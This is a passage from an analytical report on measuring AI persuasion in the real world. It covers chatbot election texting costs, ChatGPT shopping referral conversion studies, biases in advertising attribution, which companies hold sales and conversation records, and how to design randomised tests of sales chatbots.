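| The same, with $1 offered for chatting | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Paying people on Prolific to chat | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |
| YouTube advert that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |

The comparison depends heavily on the last row. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of the video's effect would survive outside the experiment. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%, partly because field experiments on campaigns usually find such small effects. They acknowledge that they didn't reduce the chatbot's effect at all.

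Changing these assumptions can shrink or reverse the chatbot's advantage. If the chatbot kept only half its effect, it would cost between $96 and $148 per persuaded voter, and most of its advantage would disappear. If adverts kept 14% of theirs, they would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. The price of advertising matters just as much. Chen and colleagues used $50 per 1,000 views, based on what campaign practitioners reported paying in 2024, but Google's own figures were $2.70 to $8.10. At those prices, adverts would cost $5 to $16 per persuaded voter even under the 1% assumption. The safest reading is that chatbots weren't clearly cheaper than adverts, although the study used Claude models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may persuade better.

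Texting may be cheaper than any of the recruitment methods in the table, because the campaign already has the phone numbers. Assuming a text costs 3 cents, 100,000 texts and 1,700 conversations at 5 cents each would cost $3,085. That is about $18 per person persuaded if the campaign persuades 170 people, or $91 if it persuades 34. So an AI texting campaign that persuades almost nobody could still be a reasonable purchase, and outsiders can learn little about how persuasive the AI is from the fact that campaigns use it.

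Persuading large numbers of people can be hard even when the cost is low. Chen and colleagues estimated that chatting with every active US user of Prolific would gain about 5,500 votes, a month of YouTube adverts about 21,000, and showing the paid Meta advert to 130 million adults about 57,000.

### Is AI persuasion missing in the wild?

Tadepalli argues that if AI were as persuasive in real life as in experiments, the midterms should have provided some evidence of it. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending and lost badly. Polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points, whereas a late swing caused by AI messaging should have favoured the Republicans. Foreign influence campaigns also seem weak to him. OpenAI's first report on covert operations using its models, in 2024, covered five operations. None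 scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread, and some used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) reaches a similar view from the experiments. He accepts that chatbots persuade people who talk with them but calls this the "easy" part. He considers it harder to get someone's attention, and harder still to change a view they already hold. Tadepalli adds that people who volunteer for a study probably don't hold their opinions very strongly, and that they treat the chatbot as a trustworthy source by default.

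The point about attention is strong, and the trial by Velez and colleagues and the reply rates both support it. The election results are much weaker evidence. Most of the $187 million went on adverts made with AI's help, whereas the experiments that alarmed people tested conversations. Kalla and Broockman's average effect of zero already suggests that ordinary adverts rarely change votes in a general election, whether people or AI make them.

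Election results are also too coarse to reveal the effects that campaign chatbots could plausibly have had. If a campaign texts a million voters in a state with 3 million, 1.7% reply, and the chatbot raises support among those who reply by 10 points, the campaign gains 1,700 votes. Even if all 1,700 switched from the opponent, the margin would move by about 0.1 points, while the polls Tadepalli cites were off by about four points. An effect ten times as large would also be too small to detect.

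There is also no way to know how the Republicans would have done without the adverts, and they might have lost by more. The same problem applies when the side using AI wins. In Wisconsin, the chatbot texted voters on behalf of Chris Taylor, who won easily, but her victory isn't good evidence that AI texting works because we don't know how she would have done without it. If AI had changed minds before the final polls, those polls would already have included the change, so it would not have appeared as a late swing.

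Tadepalli's evidence is good evidence against very large effects, because somebody would have noticed if chatbots were moving votes by ten points across whole electorates. It is only weak evidence against the more modest claim that AI gains a campaign a few thousand votes.

The evidence from influence operations has a different weakness, because the operations may not aim to change beliefs. Jackson and Hendrix (2026) report in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* that Russian operations now mostly try to change what people talk about. Researchers at Clemson University traced invented stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, from social media to Google searches. Such an operation could succeed without persuading anyone, so a study of belief change would miss its effect. OpenAI's 2024 report also covers models that are now more than two years old.

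Campaigns could measure the effect of their chatbots much better than anyone could from election results. Detecting a difference of 0.17 points between everyone who got a text and everyone who didn't would take more than a million survey responses per group. But a campaign could wait until voters reply, then randomly give half of them a persuasive chatbot and the other half one that only explains how to vote. Broockman and Kalla's conversations about recycling served the same purpose. If the effect were 10 points, about 400 survey responses per group would probably be enough to detect it, and Vector's chatbots had at least 20,000 conversations in the first half of 2026. Vendors told Javaid that their clients are reluctant even to say publicly that they use the technology, partly because candidates don't want to share their "secret sauce".

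## Published conversion figures without random assignment

Some companies publish conversion figures for AI. Most compare people who reached a website through a link in ChatGPT or another chatbot with people who came from a search engine, an email or an advert. Nobody assigned the visitors at random. Several marketing firms report that chatbot visitors buy more often than other visitors, sometimes many times more often, but the largest study found that they buy less often than most other visitors.

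### The largest study of ChatGPT referrals

In August 2024 ChatGPT began showing links to shops when users asked about products. *ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites* (Kaiser and Schulze, 2026) tracked the results for a year using the Google Analytics accounts of 973 shopping websites with combined sales of about $20 billion. Shops couldn't pay for the links at the time. The links brought 4.9 million visits and 50,251 orders, a conversion rate of 1.0%. Across all channels, the sites had 10.5 billion visits and about 165 million orders, a rate of 1.6%.

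ChatGPT might send people to different kinds of shops, or more of them might be on phones. Kaiser and Schulze therefore compared channels while adjusting for the website, type of device and month. Their main results cover February to July 2025:

| Channel | Visits (millions) | Likelihood of an order, compared with a ChatGPT visit | Revenue per visit, compared with a ChatGPT visit |
|---|---|---|---|
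| Affiliates (sites that earn commission on sales) | 42.5 | +86% | +$3.57 |
| Search adverts | 1,530.0 | +45% | +$1.95 |
| Direct (typing the address, for example) | 1,269.6 | +33% | +$3.07 |
| Email | 215.9 | +32% | +$2.69 |
| Links on other websites | 353.5 | +24% | +$1.61 |
| Unpaid search results | 1,427.3 | +13% | +$1.01 |
| Social media adverts | 337.5 | −53% | −$0.72 |
| Other | 830.5 | +44% | +$2.19 |

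ChatGPT, with 4.1 million visits, did better only than social media adverts. It did slightly worse than unpaid search, though the difference could be due to chance in six of the 12 alternative analyses.

ChatGPT's results improved during the year. Kaiser and Schulze's totals for overlapping periods imply these figures:

| Period | ChatGPT visits per week | Conversion rate | Average order | Revenue per visit |
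|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 to January 2025 | 28,000 | 0.76% | $152 | $1.15 |
| February to April 2025 | 100,000 | 0.89% | $138 | $1.23 |
| May to July 2025 | 210,000 | 1.14% | $136 | $1.56 |

Orders became more common but smaller, so revenue per visit rose less than the conversion rate did. Three of the researchers' four forecasting models predicted that ChatGPT would still trail unpaid search a year later. The data are now more than a year old, and Frankfurt School's *Where ChatGPT already works in online shopping* (2026) notes that chatbot companies have since introduced instant checkout and AI agents that shop for people.

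Kaiser works for Grips Intelligence, the market research company that supplied the data. According to the paper, the company had no role in the study's design or interpretation. Grips also has less to gain from a flattering result than a firm that sells chatbot marketing.

### What marketing firms report

Kaiser and Schulze quote two much more favourable figures. *The Conversion Advantage* (Fusco, 2025), a study of 100 online shops by the analytics firm ThoughtMetric, found that 6.7% of visits from ChatGPT led to an order in May 2025, compared with 3.9% of visits from Google. The marketing agency Seer Interactive found conversion rates of 15.9% for ChatGPT and 1.8% for unpaid search on a single client's website, where AI sources had produced 1,370 conversions in total.

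The gap was much smaller when the agency looked at more clients. Seer Interactive's *The AI Search Landscape, Beyond the SEO VS GEO Hype* gives conversion rates of 15.9% for the chatbot Perplexity and 9.77% for unpaid search. Chatbot visitors converted 1.6 times as often as search visitors, down from about nine times, mostly because the rate for search was much higher.

Part of the disagreement comes from what each study counts as a conversion. Kaiser and Schulze count only purchases. Some of Seer's healthcare pages convert more than 30% of visitors, which suggests that many of its conversions are enquiries or sign-ups. Ahrefs' *The ChatGPT Traffic Playbook* reports that AI search brought the company 0.5% of its visits and 12.1% of its sign-ups, but Ahrefs sells marketing software, and it warns that other sites may see different results. The headline claim of Microsoft Clarity's *AI Traffic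 Converts at 3x the Rate of Other Channels* is based on news and publishing sites, so it provides little evidence about shopping.

Conversion figures also depend on how a study averages its data. Kaiser and Schulze's 973 sites convert 1.6% of all visits, but the average of the sites' weekly rates is 3.3%, because that average counts small sites with high rates as much as huge ones. So the 3.9% for Google visitors in Fusco's study doesn't necessarily conflict with Kaiser and Schulze's data.

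Whether ChatGPT or search converts better can depend on which searches are counted. According to Search Engine Land, the agency Visibility Labs found that ChatGPT visits converted at 1.81% in 2025, compared with 1.39% for "non-branded" searches, which don't include the shop's name. Someone who searches for a shop by name has often already chosen it, so leaving those searches out lowers the rate for search. Kaiser and Schulze don't separate the two kinds, and in their data search converts slightly better.

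### Where the errors come from

Even a study with sensible definitions can mislead, because people who click a chatbot's link, like those who opened the camping shop's chat, may already be close to buying. Suppose 100 people are looking for a tent, and five of them will buy one from the camping shop. If they use Google, all 100 visit the shop's website to compare tents, and the conversion rate is 5%. If they ask ChatGPT, 80 of them read the comparison in the chat, lose interest and never visit. The other 20 click the link and five buy, so the conversion rate is 25%, even though the shop sells the same number of tents. Visibility Labs similarly suggests that its own result arose because people narrow down what they want in the chat and arrive closer to buying.

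Last-click attribution usually gives ChatGPT too little credit for sales. Nordqvist (2026), in *ChatGPT referrals converted better than paid social in an online retail study*, gives the example of someone who asks a chatbot which espresso machine fits under a low cabinet and later returns to the shop through a search result, so the records may credit the sale to search. Kaiser and Schulze used last-click data and acknowledge that it understates channels that mainly help people discover products. Last-click attribution can also give ChatGPT too much credit, for instance when a friend recommends a tent and the customer asks ChatGPT only for the link.

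A new channel can also take sales from an old one. Suppose the camping shop gets 150 orders a month through Google and 50 directly, from people who type in its web address. A year later it gets 138 through Google, 48 directly and 17 through ChatGPT. A report on ChatGPT would show 17 orders, but the shop's total has risen by only three.

A tool's conversion rate can rise just because different people start using it. Suppose ChatGPT sends a shop only curious visitors in January, who convert at 0.5%, and by July it also sends an equal number of regular shoppers, who convert at 1.5%. The overall rate doubles to 1%, although nobody has become easier to persuade. Kaiser and Schulze think ChatGPT's conversion rate rose partly because people were getting better at using it. Their evidence is that ChatGPT compares better with other channels on websites whose visitors are younger or keener on technology.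 But a comparison between websites can't show whether people got better at using ChatGPT or different people started using it. Kaiser and Schulze also say conversion may have risen only because people were buying cheaper things.

Finally, marketing firms choose which results to publish, and those that sell chatbot marketing have a reason to publicise high numbers. Suppose an agency has 20 clients, each of which gets 100 visits from ChatGPT, and each visitor has a 2% chance of converting, the same as a search visitor. There is still about a 65% chance that at least one client will see a rate of 5% or more, which the agency could publish as a case study. There is no evidence that Seer or ThoughtMetric picked their results this way, and some companies do publish unfavourable ones. For example, Kaiser and Schulze cite a report by Adobe that AI visits converted 9% less often than others.

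They also have a reason to misread other people's figures. In its *LLMs and Google Referral Conversion Study*, Digital Thrive AI tells businesses that AI visitors convert at significantly higher rates than search visitors. It describes a "landmark study" of 973 shopping sites with $20 billion in revenue, covering August 2024 to July 2025. The description matches Kaiser and Schulze's study, which found the opposite.

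### Checking the estimates against random tests

Advertising can show how large these errors are, because researchers have sometimes had both ordinary records and a randomised test of the same adverts. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, report experiments at eBay. They found no measurable short-term benefit from adverts on searches that included eBay's name. When eBay stopped paying for those adverts, it kept 99.5% of the clicks because people used the free link instead.

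For other searches, eBay switched its adverts off in randomly chosen regions. Simple estimates from past records suggested the adverts earned a return of more than 4,100%, or about 1,600% after adjusting for region and time. The experiment found a loss of 63%. The adverts brought in new and occasional customers, but most of the money went on clicks from regular customers who would have bought anyway.

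Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, made the same kind of comparison for 15 Facebook campaigns from 2015. Facebook had randomly kept some users from seeing each campaign. In one retailer's campaign, the purchase rate was 0.045% in the group eligible to see the adverts and 0.033% in the control group. Only 37% of the eligible group saw an advert, so the effect on those who did was 0.012/0.37, or about 0.033 percentage points. They bought at a rate of 0.079%, so without the adverts the rate would have been about 0.046%, and the lift was 73%. (To protect the advertisers, the researchers multiplied all the rates by a secret constant, which doesn't affect the lift.)

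Then the researchers ignored the control group, as an advertiser without an experiment would have to. They compared people who had seen the adverts with eligible people who hadn't. They also tried comparing only people who seemed equally likely to see the adverts, judging by their age, neighbourhood, activity on Facebook and Facebook's own targeting score. The results for four of the campaigns show how unpredictable the errors were:

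| Advertiser | Lift from comparing people who saw the adverts with people who didn't | Lift after adjusting for differences between them | Lift in the randomised test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer, 25.6 million users | 216% | 99% | 73% |
| Online shop, 18.5 million users | 578% | 306% | 450% |
| Online shop, 71.1 million users | 3,974% | 1,724% | 2.4% |
| Retailer, 9.8 million users | 26% | −13% | 2.4% |

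The paper reports the simple comparisons as ratios (316%, 678%, 4,074% and 126%), so the table shows each one minus 100 to give the percentage increase.

In the third campaign, only 6.6% of eligible users saw an advert. Gordon and colleagues suspect that this let Facebook's system pick the people most likely to buy. In half of the 14 campaigns that tracked purchases, the estimates were consistently wrong by more than a factor of three. They were usually too high but sometimes too low, so advertisers can't correct them by dividing by a standard number.

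*Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) repeated the exercise with 663 Facebook experiments and more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user, but the estimates made without random assignment were still too high. The median lift in purchases was 5% in the randomised tests, compared with 24% using a recent machine-learning method and 64% using an older matching method. The errors were smaller for campaigns aimed at a broad audience than for those aimed at people who had probably already dealt with the advertiser. The researchers blame missing data, because Facebook decides which advert to show in a split-second auction and doesn't store all the information it uses.

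Kaiser and Schulze could adjust for far less, only the website, device and month. Their errors may be smaller than Facebook's, or even in the opposite direction, because users chose to click ChatGPT's links and no advertising system was targeting likely buyers. Kaiser and Schulze also mention plans for paid adverts in ChatGPT. If an algorithm decides who sees those adverts, their conversion figures will probably have the same problem as Facebook's.

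### What the figures can still show

Figures like these are useful for measuring how much business comes through a channel. From May to July 2025, ChatGPT links accounted for 33,680 of the 51.4 million orders on the websites Kaiser and Schulze studied, or about one in 1,500. Even if ChatGPT had caused all of those orders, plus nine times as many credited to other channels, its share would still have been under 1%. ChatGPT wasn't yet selling much on these sites, but that doesn't show it is bad at selling. One reason may be that few people used it to shop. Kaiser and Schulze cite an estimate that only 2.1% of ChatGPT conversations involve products people can buy.

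Trends in volume are also fairly reliable. Weekly visits from ChatGPT rose more than sevenfold over the year, and none of the biases seems likely to produce growth that large. The rise in the conversion rate from 0.76% to 1.14% is less certain because the mix of visitors may have changed.

Observational figures can also suggest where to run an experiment. ChatGPT's share of visits was 4.6 times as high on websites selling complicated products, such as vehicles, financial products and business services, as on sites selling simple ones. On the complicated-product sites, visitors from ChatGPT also converted more often than those from email or unpaid search. Schulze told Frankfurt School that ChatGPT can already create value for complex products by making alternatives comparable. That may be right, but a "purchase" can mean different things on a car site and a sports site, and people who research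 a car in ChatGPT may be more serious buyers to begin with.

A car dealer can't settle this alone, because it doesn't control who asks ChatGPT about cars. OpenAI could do it by leaving the dealer's link out of answers to a random group of users, then comparing the dealer's total sales to that group with its total sales to a group that could see the link. Facebook's experiments work in much the same way. When a campaign wins the auction for someone in the control group, Facebook shows that person the runner-up's advert instead.

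## The sales records that companies keep to themselves

Testing whether a link in ChatGPT sells more cars requires one record of who saw the link and another of who bought a car. OpenAI has the first and the dealer has the second. Evidence on AI persuasion is usually split between companies in this way, and outsiders have seen only small parts of it.

### Who has which records

The table lists the main holders of these records in late 2026. The entries for call-analytics, texting and fundraising firms describe what such services normally involve, so individual firms may keep more or less data.

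| Holder | Conversation | Purchase or donation | Refund or cancellation | Random holdout group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online retailer with its own chatbot | Yes | Yes | Yes | For features it chooses to test |
| Advertising platform, such as Facebook | No, only views and clicks | If the advertiser reports it | Seldom | Yes, in lift tests |
| Vendor of AI sales agents | Yes | For some conversations | If the client shares it | In some trials |
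| Sales-call analytics firm | Recording and transcript | From the client's sales system | Seldom | Seldom |
| Campaign texting firm | Texts and replies | No | Requests to stop | If the campaign asks for one |
| Fundraising platform | No | Yes | Yes | If the campaign asks for one |
| OpenAI, for adverts in ChatGPT | Yes | If the advertiser reports it | No standard field | Through outside partners |
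| Google, for checkout in its AI products | Yes | Yes | Shared with the retailer to some extent | None publicly described |

Retailers have the most complete records, including transcripts, though the retailer in Fang and colleagues' study withheld its transcripts. Returns are easy to store. *Order Purchase/Return/Refund/Cancellation*, a technical guide from Optimizely, which sells software for running website tests, describes an order record that can mark a purchase, return, refund or cancellation. Complaints are often kept in a separate customer-service system, so matching them to a chat may take extra work.

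Most of what retailers have learned about AI is probably unpublished. Fang and colleagues, for example, report seven experiments at a company that had more than 40 uses for generative AI by 2024 and more than 60 by 2025. Retailers also want shoppers' conversations with AI to happen on their own sites, according to PYMNTS's *BigCommerce and Firmly Hand Every Merchant a Walmart-Style AI Agent* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) reports that Amazon blocks outside shopping agents.

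A vendor of AI sales agents can observe the same agent in many shops, but it depends on its clients to learn the outcomes of conversations. Tannenbaum's company could link fewer than a fifth of its conversations to an outcome. Sales-call analytics firms such as Gong record human salespeople, so their archives could show how AI compares with ordinary staff. But salespeople choose whom to call, so a call may end in a sale because the customer was already keen to buy.

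A political texting firm knows who replied, but ballots are secret, so it can't see how anyone voted. The fundraising platforms ActBlue and WinRed report the donations they pass on to federal candidates, and the Federal Election Commission publishes them. Anyone can look up many of these donations, but the public records don't show which text message or chatbot prompted them.

For AI, the model version and its instructions are also very important fields. In the sponsored-book experiment, the chatbot's instructions mattered much more than which model it used. A company must know its chatbot's instructions but may not store them with each order. Without that record, an analyst can't tell whether sales rose because the model improved or because someone told it to push harder. Salvi and colleagues also note that these systems are difficult to audit without their objectives, constraints and logs.

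### Adverts inside ChatGPT

In February 2026, OpenAI began showing adverts in ChatGPT to adults in the US on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). By August it had extended them to the UK, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. AdExchanger reports that revenue from the adverts has reached a rate of $1 billion a year.

The adverts appear below ChatGPT's answers with a label, and OpenAI says they don't influence the answers. The chatbot in the sponsored-book experiment, by contrast, argued for particular books. Sales from ChatGPT's adverts would show how well a labelled advert does beside a relevant conversation, but would reveal little about whether ChatGPT could talk someone into buying.

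AI helps choose which advert appears. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that a custom language model interprets what the user wants over several messages. OpenAI's system can also use the user's past chats and responses to earlier adverts. *Ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's guide for advertisers, adds that a campaign can aim for conversions instead of views or clicks. The system may then pick people who were likely to buy anyway, as Gordon and colleagues suspected happened on Facebook.

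Suppose someone asks ChatGPT about tents and clicks the camping shop's advert. OpenAI's *Conversion Measurement* explains how OpenAI learns about the sale:

1. The link to the shop carries a code for that click, and a small program on the shop's website saves the code in a cookie.
2. When the customer orders a tent, the shop sends OpenAI a record of the order with the code, and OpenAI matches the order to the click.
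3. If the code is missing, the shop can send a scrambled version of the customer's contact details for OpenAI to match instead.
4. For some orders that it can't match, OpenAI may estimate how many came from adverts, using patterns in the orders it could match.

OpenAI could therefore connect a conversation, an advert and an order. The shop gets only campaign totals, such as views, clicks, spending and conversions, and some of those conversions may be estimates. It can't see what the customer asked. PPC Land reports that OpenAI now also counts purchases made within a day by people who saw an advert without clicking it. Some of those people would have bought anyway.

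OpenAI's *Supported Events* lists 13 types of event that advertisers can send to the company, including orders, free trials and new subscriptions. There is no standard event for a refund, cancellation or complaint. Advertisers could define custom events for these, but the list doesn't require them to. If they don't, a customer who cancels a subscription the next day looks the same to OpenAI as one who stays for years.

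These records have no obvious holdout group. Subscribers on the more expensive plans see no adverts, and free users can turn adverts off in exchange for fewer messages, but both groups chose their plan or setting. BlueAlpha, a firm that promotes regional tests like eBay's, explains in *How to Measure Whether ChatGPT Ads Actually Drive Revenue* that advertisers have been able to run them since OpenAI let them target adverts by location in May 2026.

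In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it was exploring such tests with three measurement firms, and publicised some early results. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) gives three of them:

- WeightWatchers paid 15.3% less per customer credited to ChatGPT adverts than its benchmark for search adverts.
- 93% of the visitors that ChatGPT adverts sent to Portland Leather were new.
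- The wellness brand Dose saw a statistically significant lift, with 67% of the extra purchases coming from new customers.

Only the Dose result measures lift, and the article doesn't include its size. The other two results show who arrived and which sales OpenAI got credit for.

Other advertisers' figures are less favourable. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*, estimates that a click on a ChatGPT advert is worth about $0.26 at Google's rate of return, but one known account paid $1.72. These comparisons aren't randomised either. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT ads drive over 1% of BestMoney owner's finance conversions*, reports that the marketing chief of the company that owns the financial comparison site BestMoney wants advertisers to measure "lift, not last click".

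### Checkout inside AI assistants

If people paid inside a chatbot, one company could see both the conversation and the sale. OpenAI tried this in September 2025 with Instant Checkout, which began with Etsy sellers. Fortune (2025) reported plans to add more than a million merchants that use Shopify's software. But by March 2026 only about a dozen were selling through AI tools, according to Shopify's president in Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from 'Instant Checkout' ChatGPT feature months after launch*. OpenAI scaled the feature back that month.

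Retailers handled returns and customer support even when customers paid inside ChatGPT, according to Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT's Instant Checkout* (2026). OpenAI would have seen the order but not necessarily whether the customer was happy with it. Forrester finds that most merchants with apps in ChatGPT now send customers to their own websites to pay, which puts the sale back in the retailer's records.

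Google is still expanding its checkout service, which lets customers buy inside AI Mode, its conversational search, or its chatbot Gemini. The retailer remains the legal seller. Google says in its answers to developers that it and the retailer exchange records of checkouts, orders and transactions, and that retailers can tell these orders from those on their own sites. Google's *How we're helping retailers thrive with new Universal Commerce Protocol features* describes plans to extend the service to Canada, Australia and later the UK, and to hotels and food delivery. Google may end up with the best record of AI-assisted purchases, but customers would still report faulty products to the retailer first.

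### Questions that only company records can answer

A message's effect in deployment depends on its reach, engagement, how much each engaged person changes, and how long the change lasts. Advertising platforms and texting firms have the best records of reach, because they log every advert and text they deliver. Companies that run the chatbots know who engaged and for how long. Measuring how much people changed requires a holdout group, whoever owns the data. Retailers and fundraising platforms hold most of the records of returns, repeat orders and cancelled monthly donations, which help show how long the change lasts. A large retailer with its own chatbot comes closest to having data on all four factors.

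Company records also cover people who never join studies, because a shop logs every visitor. Companies can track the same customers for years, long enough to see whether they come to trust a chatbot more or learn to ignore it.

Rare but serious effects are even harder to study with volunteers. Suppose a chatbot persuades one customer in 10,000 to spend $500 that they can't afford. Average spending rises by five cents per customer, and the conversion rate barely moves. An experiment with 2,000 participants would probably include no such customer, but a retailer with five million chats a year would have about 500. The retailer would still need a holdout group of customers who don't get the chatbot, because some customers overspend without one.

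Companies that run AI assistants may have useful clues about which users are vulnerable. OpenAI told advertisers that its safeguards keep adverts out of emotionally vulnerable conversations, so it must already have some way of identifying them. OpenAI could check how often adverts appear in these conversations by mistake and what people bought afterwards, whereas a retailer sees only the order.

Finally, company records could show whether new models sell better than old ones. If a shop gives every customer a new model in late November, the Christmas rush will make the model look good. If it keeps the old model for a random 5% of customers, the difference in sales per customer shows the new model's effect. Companies have a business reason to run this test, since a newer model may cost more. The results would show how commercial persuasion changes as AI improves, which experiments with paid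 participants can only suggest.

### Why the records stay closed

The records are valuable to competitors. Tannenbaum's company used past conversations to train its sales agent, and a competitor with those transcripts could do the same. Test results can also help a rival avoid repeating expensive mistakes.

Contracts can prevent publication even when a company is willing. Some software licences forbid customers from publishing test results without permission. Lawyers call these restrictions DeWitt clauses, after David DeWitt, the computer scientist whose 1980s tests made Oracle's database look slow. A shop that rents its chatbot may therefore need the vendor's consent to publish its results. Vendors may also need their clients' consent to share those clients' sales data.

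Privacy is the companies' strongest argument for keeping sales records to themselves. Someone asking about a mattress may mention a back injury or a divorce, so removing their name may not hide who they are. The EU's data protection law limits how companies can reuse personal data, though it makes some allowance for research. OpenAI has promised to keep conversations private from advertisers. Claire Holubowskyj of Enders Analysis told Digiday that OpenAI "cannot risk eroding user trust", and that outside verification is therefore a requirement. Hackenburg and colleagues withheld most of their transcripts for a safety reason that also applies to sales chats.

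Publishing can also create legal trouble. If a company's own analysis found that its chatbot was best at selling to confused elderly customers, a regulator or a customer's lawyer could use the finding against it. A cautious company lawyer might advise against running the analysis at all. This is bad for customers, since the companies best placed to find such harm have a reason not to look for it.

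Companies also keep results private to protect their reputations. In 2014 Facebook researchers published an experiment that had changed the emotional content of nearly 700,000 users' news feeds. The effects were tiny, but many people were angry that Facebook had experimented on them without asking. Companies run tests all the time, and they understandably concluded that publishing one was riskier than running it. AI companies also risk putting off advertisers if the measured increase in sales is small, and alarming the public if it is large.

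Privacy is a good reason to withhold transcripts, but a much weaker one for withholding the average lift in a test of 100,000 people, which needn't identify anyone. Trade secrecy is a better reason to withhold current results than results for a model the company retired two years ago. The reasons for keeping average results secret are mostly commercial or legal, and these are reasonable concerns for a company, but its customers may not share them.

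### What no sales log contains

Even if a company released all its records, they would show only what people did. An order doesn't show whether the customer believed the chatbot's claims or why they bought. Someone who ordered a tent may have liked the chatbot's argument, needed a tent by Friday, or never read the reply. Transcripts help a little, but people don't usually type their reasons. The chatbot may also have changed the mind of someone who left without buying, for example by convincing them of a false claim that a rival's tents leak.

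Regret appears in sales records only if the customer acts on it. Some people in the sponsored-book experiment gave up their book once they learned of the sponsorship, but a real customer might never find out. Satisfaction ratings wouldn't necessarily help. Chat users in that experiment rated the experience more highly than search users did, but they were no more confident that the book suited them and no more likely to expect to read it.

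The log also leaves out what happens at other shops. If the camping shop's chatbot wins a customer who would have bought the same tent from a rival, the shop records an extra sale, although the total number of tents sold hasn't changed. If the chatbot annoys a customer who then buys from the rival, the log shows a visit with no order, as it would for someone only browsing. A holdout group would show how many sales the shop gains or loses on average because of the chatbot, but not where the customers came from or went. A bank or card company could follow spending from one shop to another, but it wouldn't know which customers had talked with a chatbot.

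## How to estimate persuasion from company records

Suppose the camping shop gives an analyst its records and lets her change what visitors see. Past orders can't show which customers the chatbot persuaded and which would have bought anyway, so her best first step is a randomised test on the live website.

### A live test with three groups

The analyst randomly gives each visitor one of three versions of the site. The first has no chat assistant. The second has a neutral assistant, which answers questions but has instructions not to encourage a purchase. The third has a selling assistant, which uses the same model and the same product facts but has instructions to get the visitor to buy. The results might look like this:

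| Version of the site | Buyers per 10,000 visitors | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 200 | |
| Neutral assistant | 220 | 20 |
| Selling assistant | 230 | 10 |

The gain of 20 measures the effect of answering customers' questions. Most of it probably comes from reducing friction, although some facts also persuade. The gain of 10 measures the added effect of the instruction to sell, and it better indicates whether AI can talk people into things. A shop that tested only the selling assistant against no assistant would see a gain of 30 and couldn't separate the two effects.

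Several things could still bias the comparison. Both assistants have to show the same products in the same order, or the analyst will mistake the effect of placement for persuasion. The sponsored-book experiment separated the two. Neither assistant should offer discounts that the other can't. Visitors without an assistant should see an ordinary page, not a message that nobody is available, which may have annoyed some of the control group in Fang and colleagues' chatbot test. Someone who browses on a phone and buys on a laptop may see two versions, which makes the groups look more alike than they should, so it is better to assign versions by customer account where possible. If the assistants learn from past chats, the shop should stop updating both until the test ends, or the neutral one may start to behave like the selling one.

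Getting both assistants to give customers the same facts is also difficult. Both can look up the tent's weight, but the selling assistant may mention it only when the tent is light. Choosing which facts to mention is part of selling, so its effect belongs in the second gain. If the selling assistant also writes longer replies, some of that gain may come from giving customers more information.

Comparing pushy conversations with gentle ones is risky, as Fresh and Shin (2026) explain in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* The shop randomly assigns the chatbot's instructions, but the customer and the chatbot produce the conversation together. A hesitant customer might draw out more sales talk than someone who has already chosen a tent, and hesitant customers buy less often whatever the chatbot writes. Pushy conversations could then seem to reduce sales even if pushing increases them.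 The analyst can avoid this problem by comparing all customers whose chatbot got one set of instructions with all those whose chatbot got the other.

Fresh and Shin suggest randomising a single message as another way to study what happens inside a conversation. Whenever a customer objects to the price, for example, the software could randomly choose between a reply that explains the price and one that urges the customer to buy today. The result would apply only to conversations in which the customer objects to the price.

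### How many visitors the test needs

The number of visitors in each group depends on how small a difference the analyst wants to detect:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

- n is the number of visitors in each group.
- p₁ and p₂ are the two conversion rates.
- 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, counting differences in either direction.
- 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

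Detecting a rise from 2.0% to 2.2% takes about 80,000 visitors per group. Detecting a rise from 2.0% to 2.1% takes about 315,000, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed. Detecting the selling assistant's gain, from 2.2% to 2.3%, would take about 345,000. That comparison reveals the most about persuasion, but it also needs the most visitors.

The shop can run that comparison with fewer visitors if the two assistants have the same button and greeting. It can wait until a visitor opens the chat and then choose the assistant at random. This leaves out the nine in ten visitors who never open the chat and only add noise. The ten extra buyers per 10,000 visitors all come from the 1,000 who chat, so their conversion rate rises by one percentage point, say from 8% to 9%. Detecting that rise takes about 12,200 chats per group, or about 122,000 visitors per group.

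Spending is harder to measure than conversion, because a few customers buy a great deal and most buy nothing. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 advertising experiments with large US retailers and financial firms and found that the standard deviation of customers' spending was commonly ten times the average. At that ratio, the camping shop would need about 157,000 visitors per group to detect a 10% rise in spending, twice as many as for a 10% rise in the conversion rate. Fang and colleagues' data from the day of the push-notification test are noisier still, with average spending of about 3 cents and a standard deviation of $1.51.

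An earlier version of the paper, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013), works through a typical campaign that costs 14 cents per person. The retailer keeps half of each sale as gross profit, and people spend $7 on average, with a standard deviation of $75. To earn a 25% return, the adverts must raise sales by 35 cents per person. The retailer would very probably detect that effect with a million people in each group, but would miss it 74% of the time with 100,000 in each.

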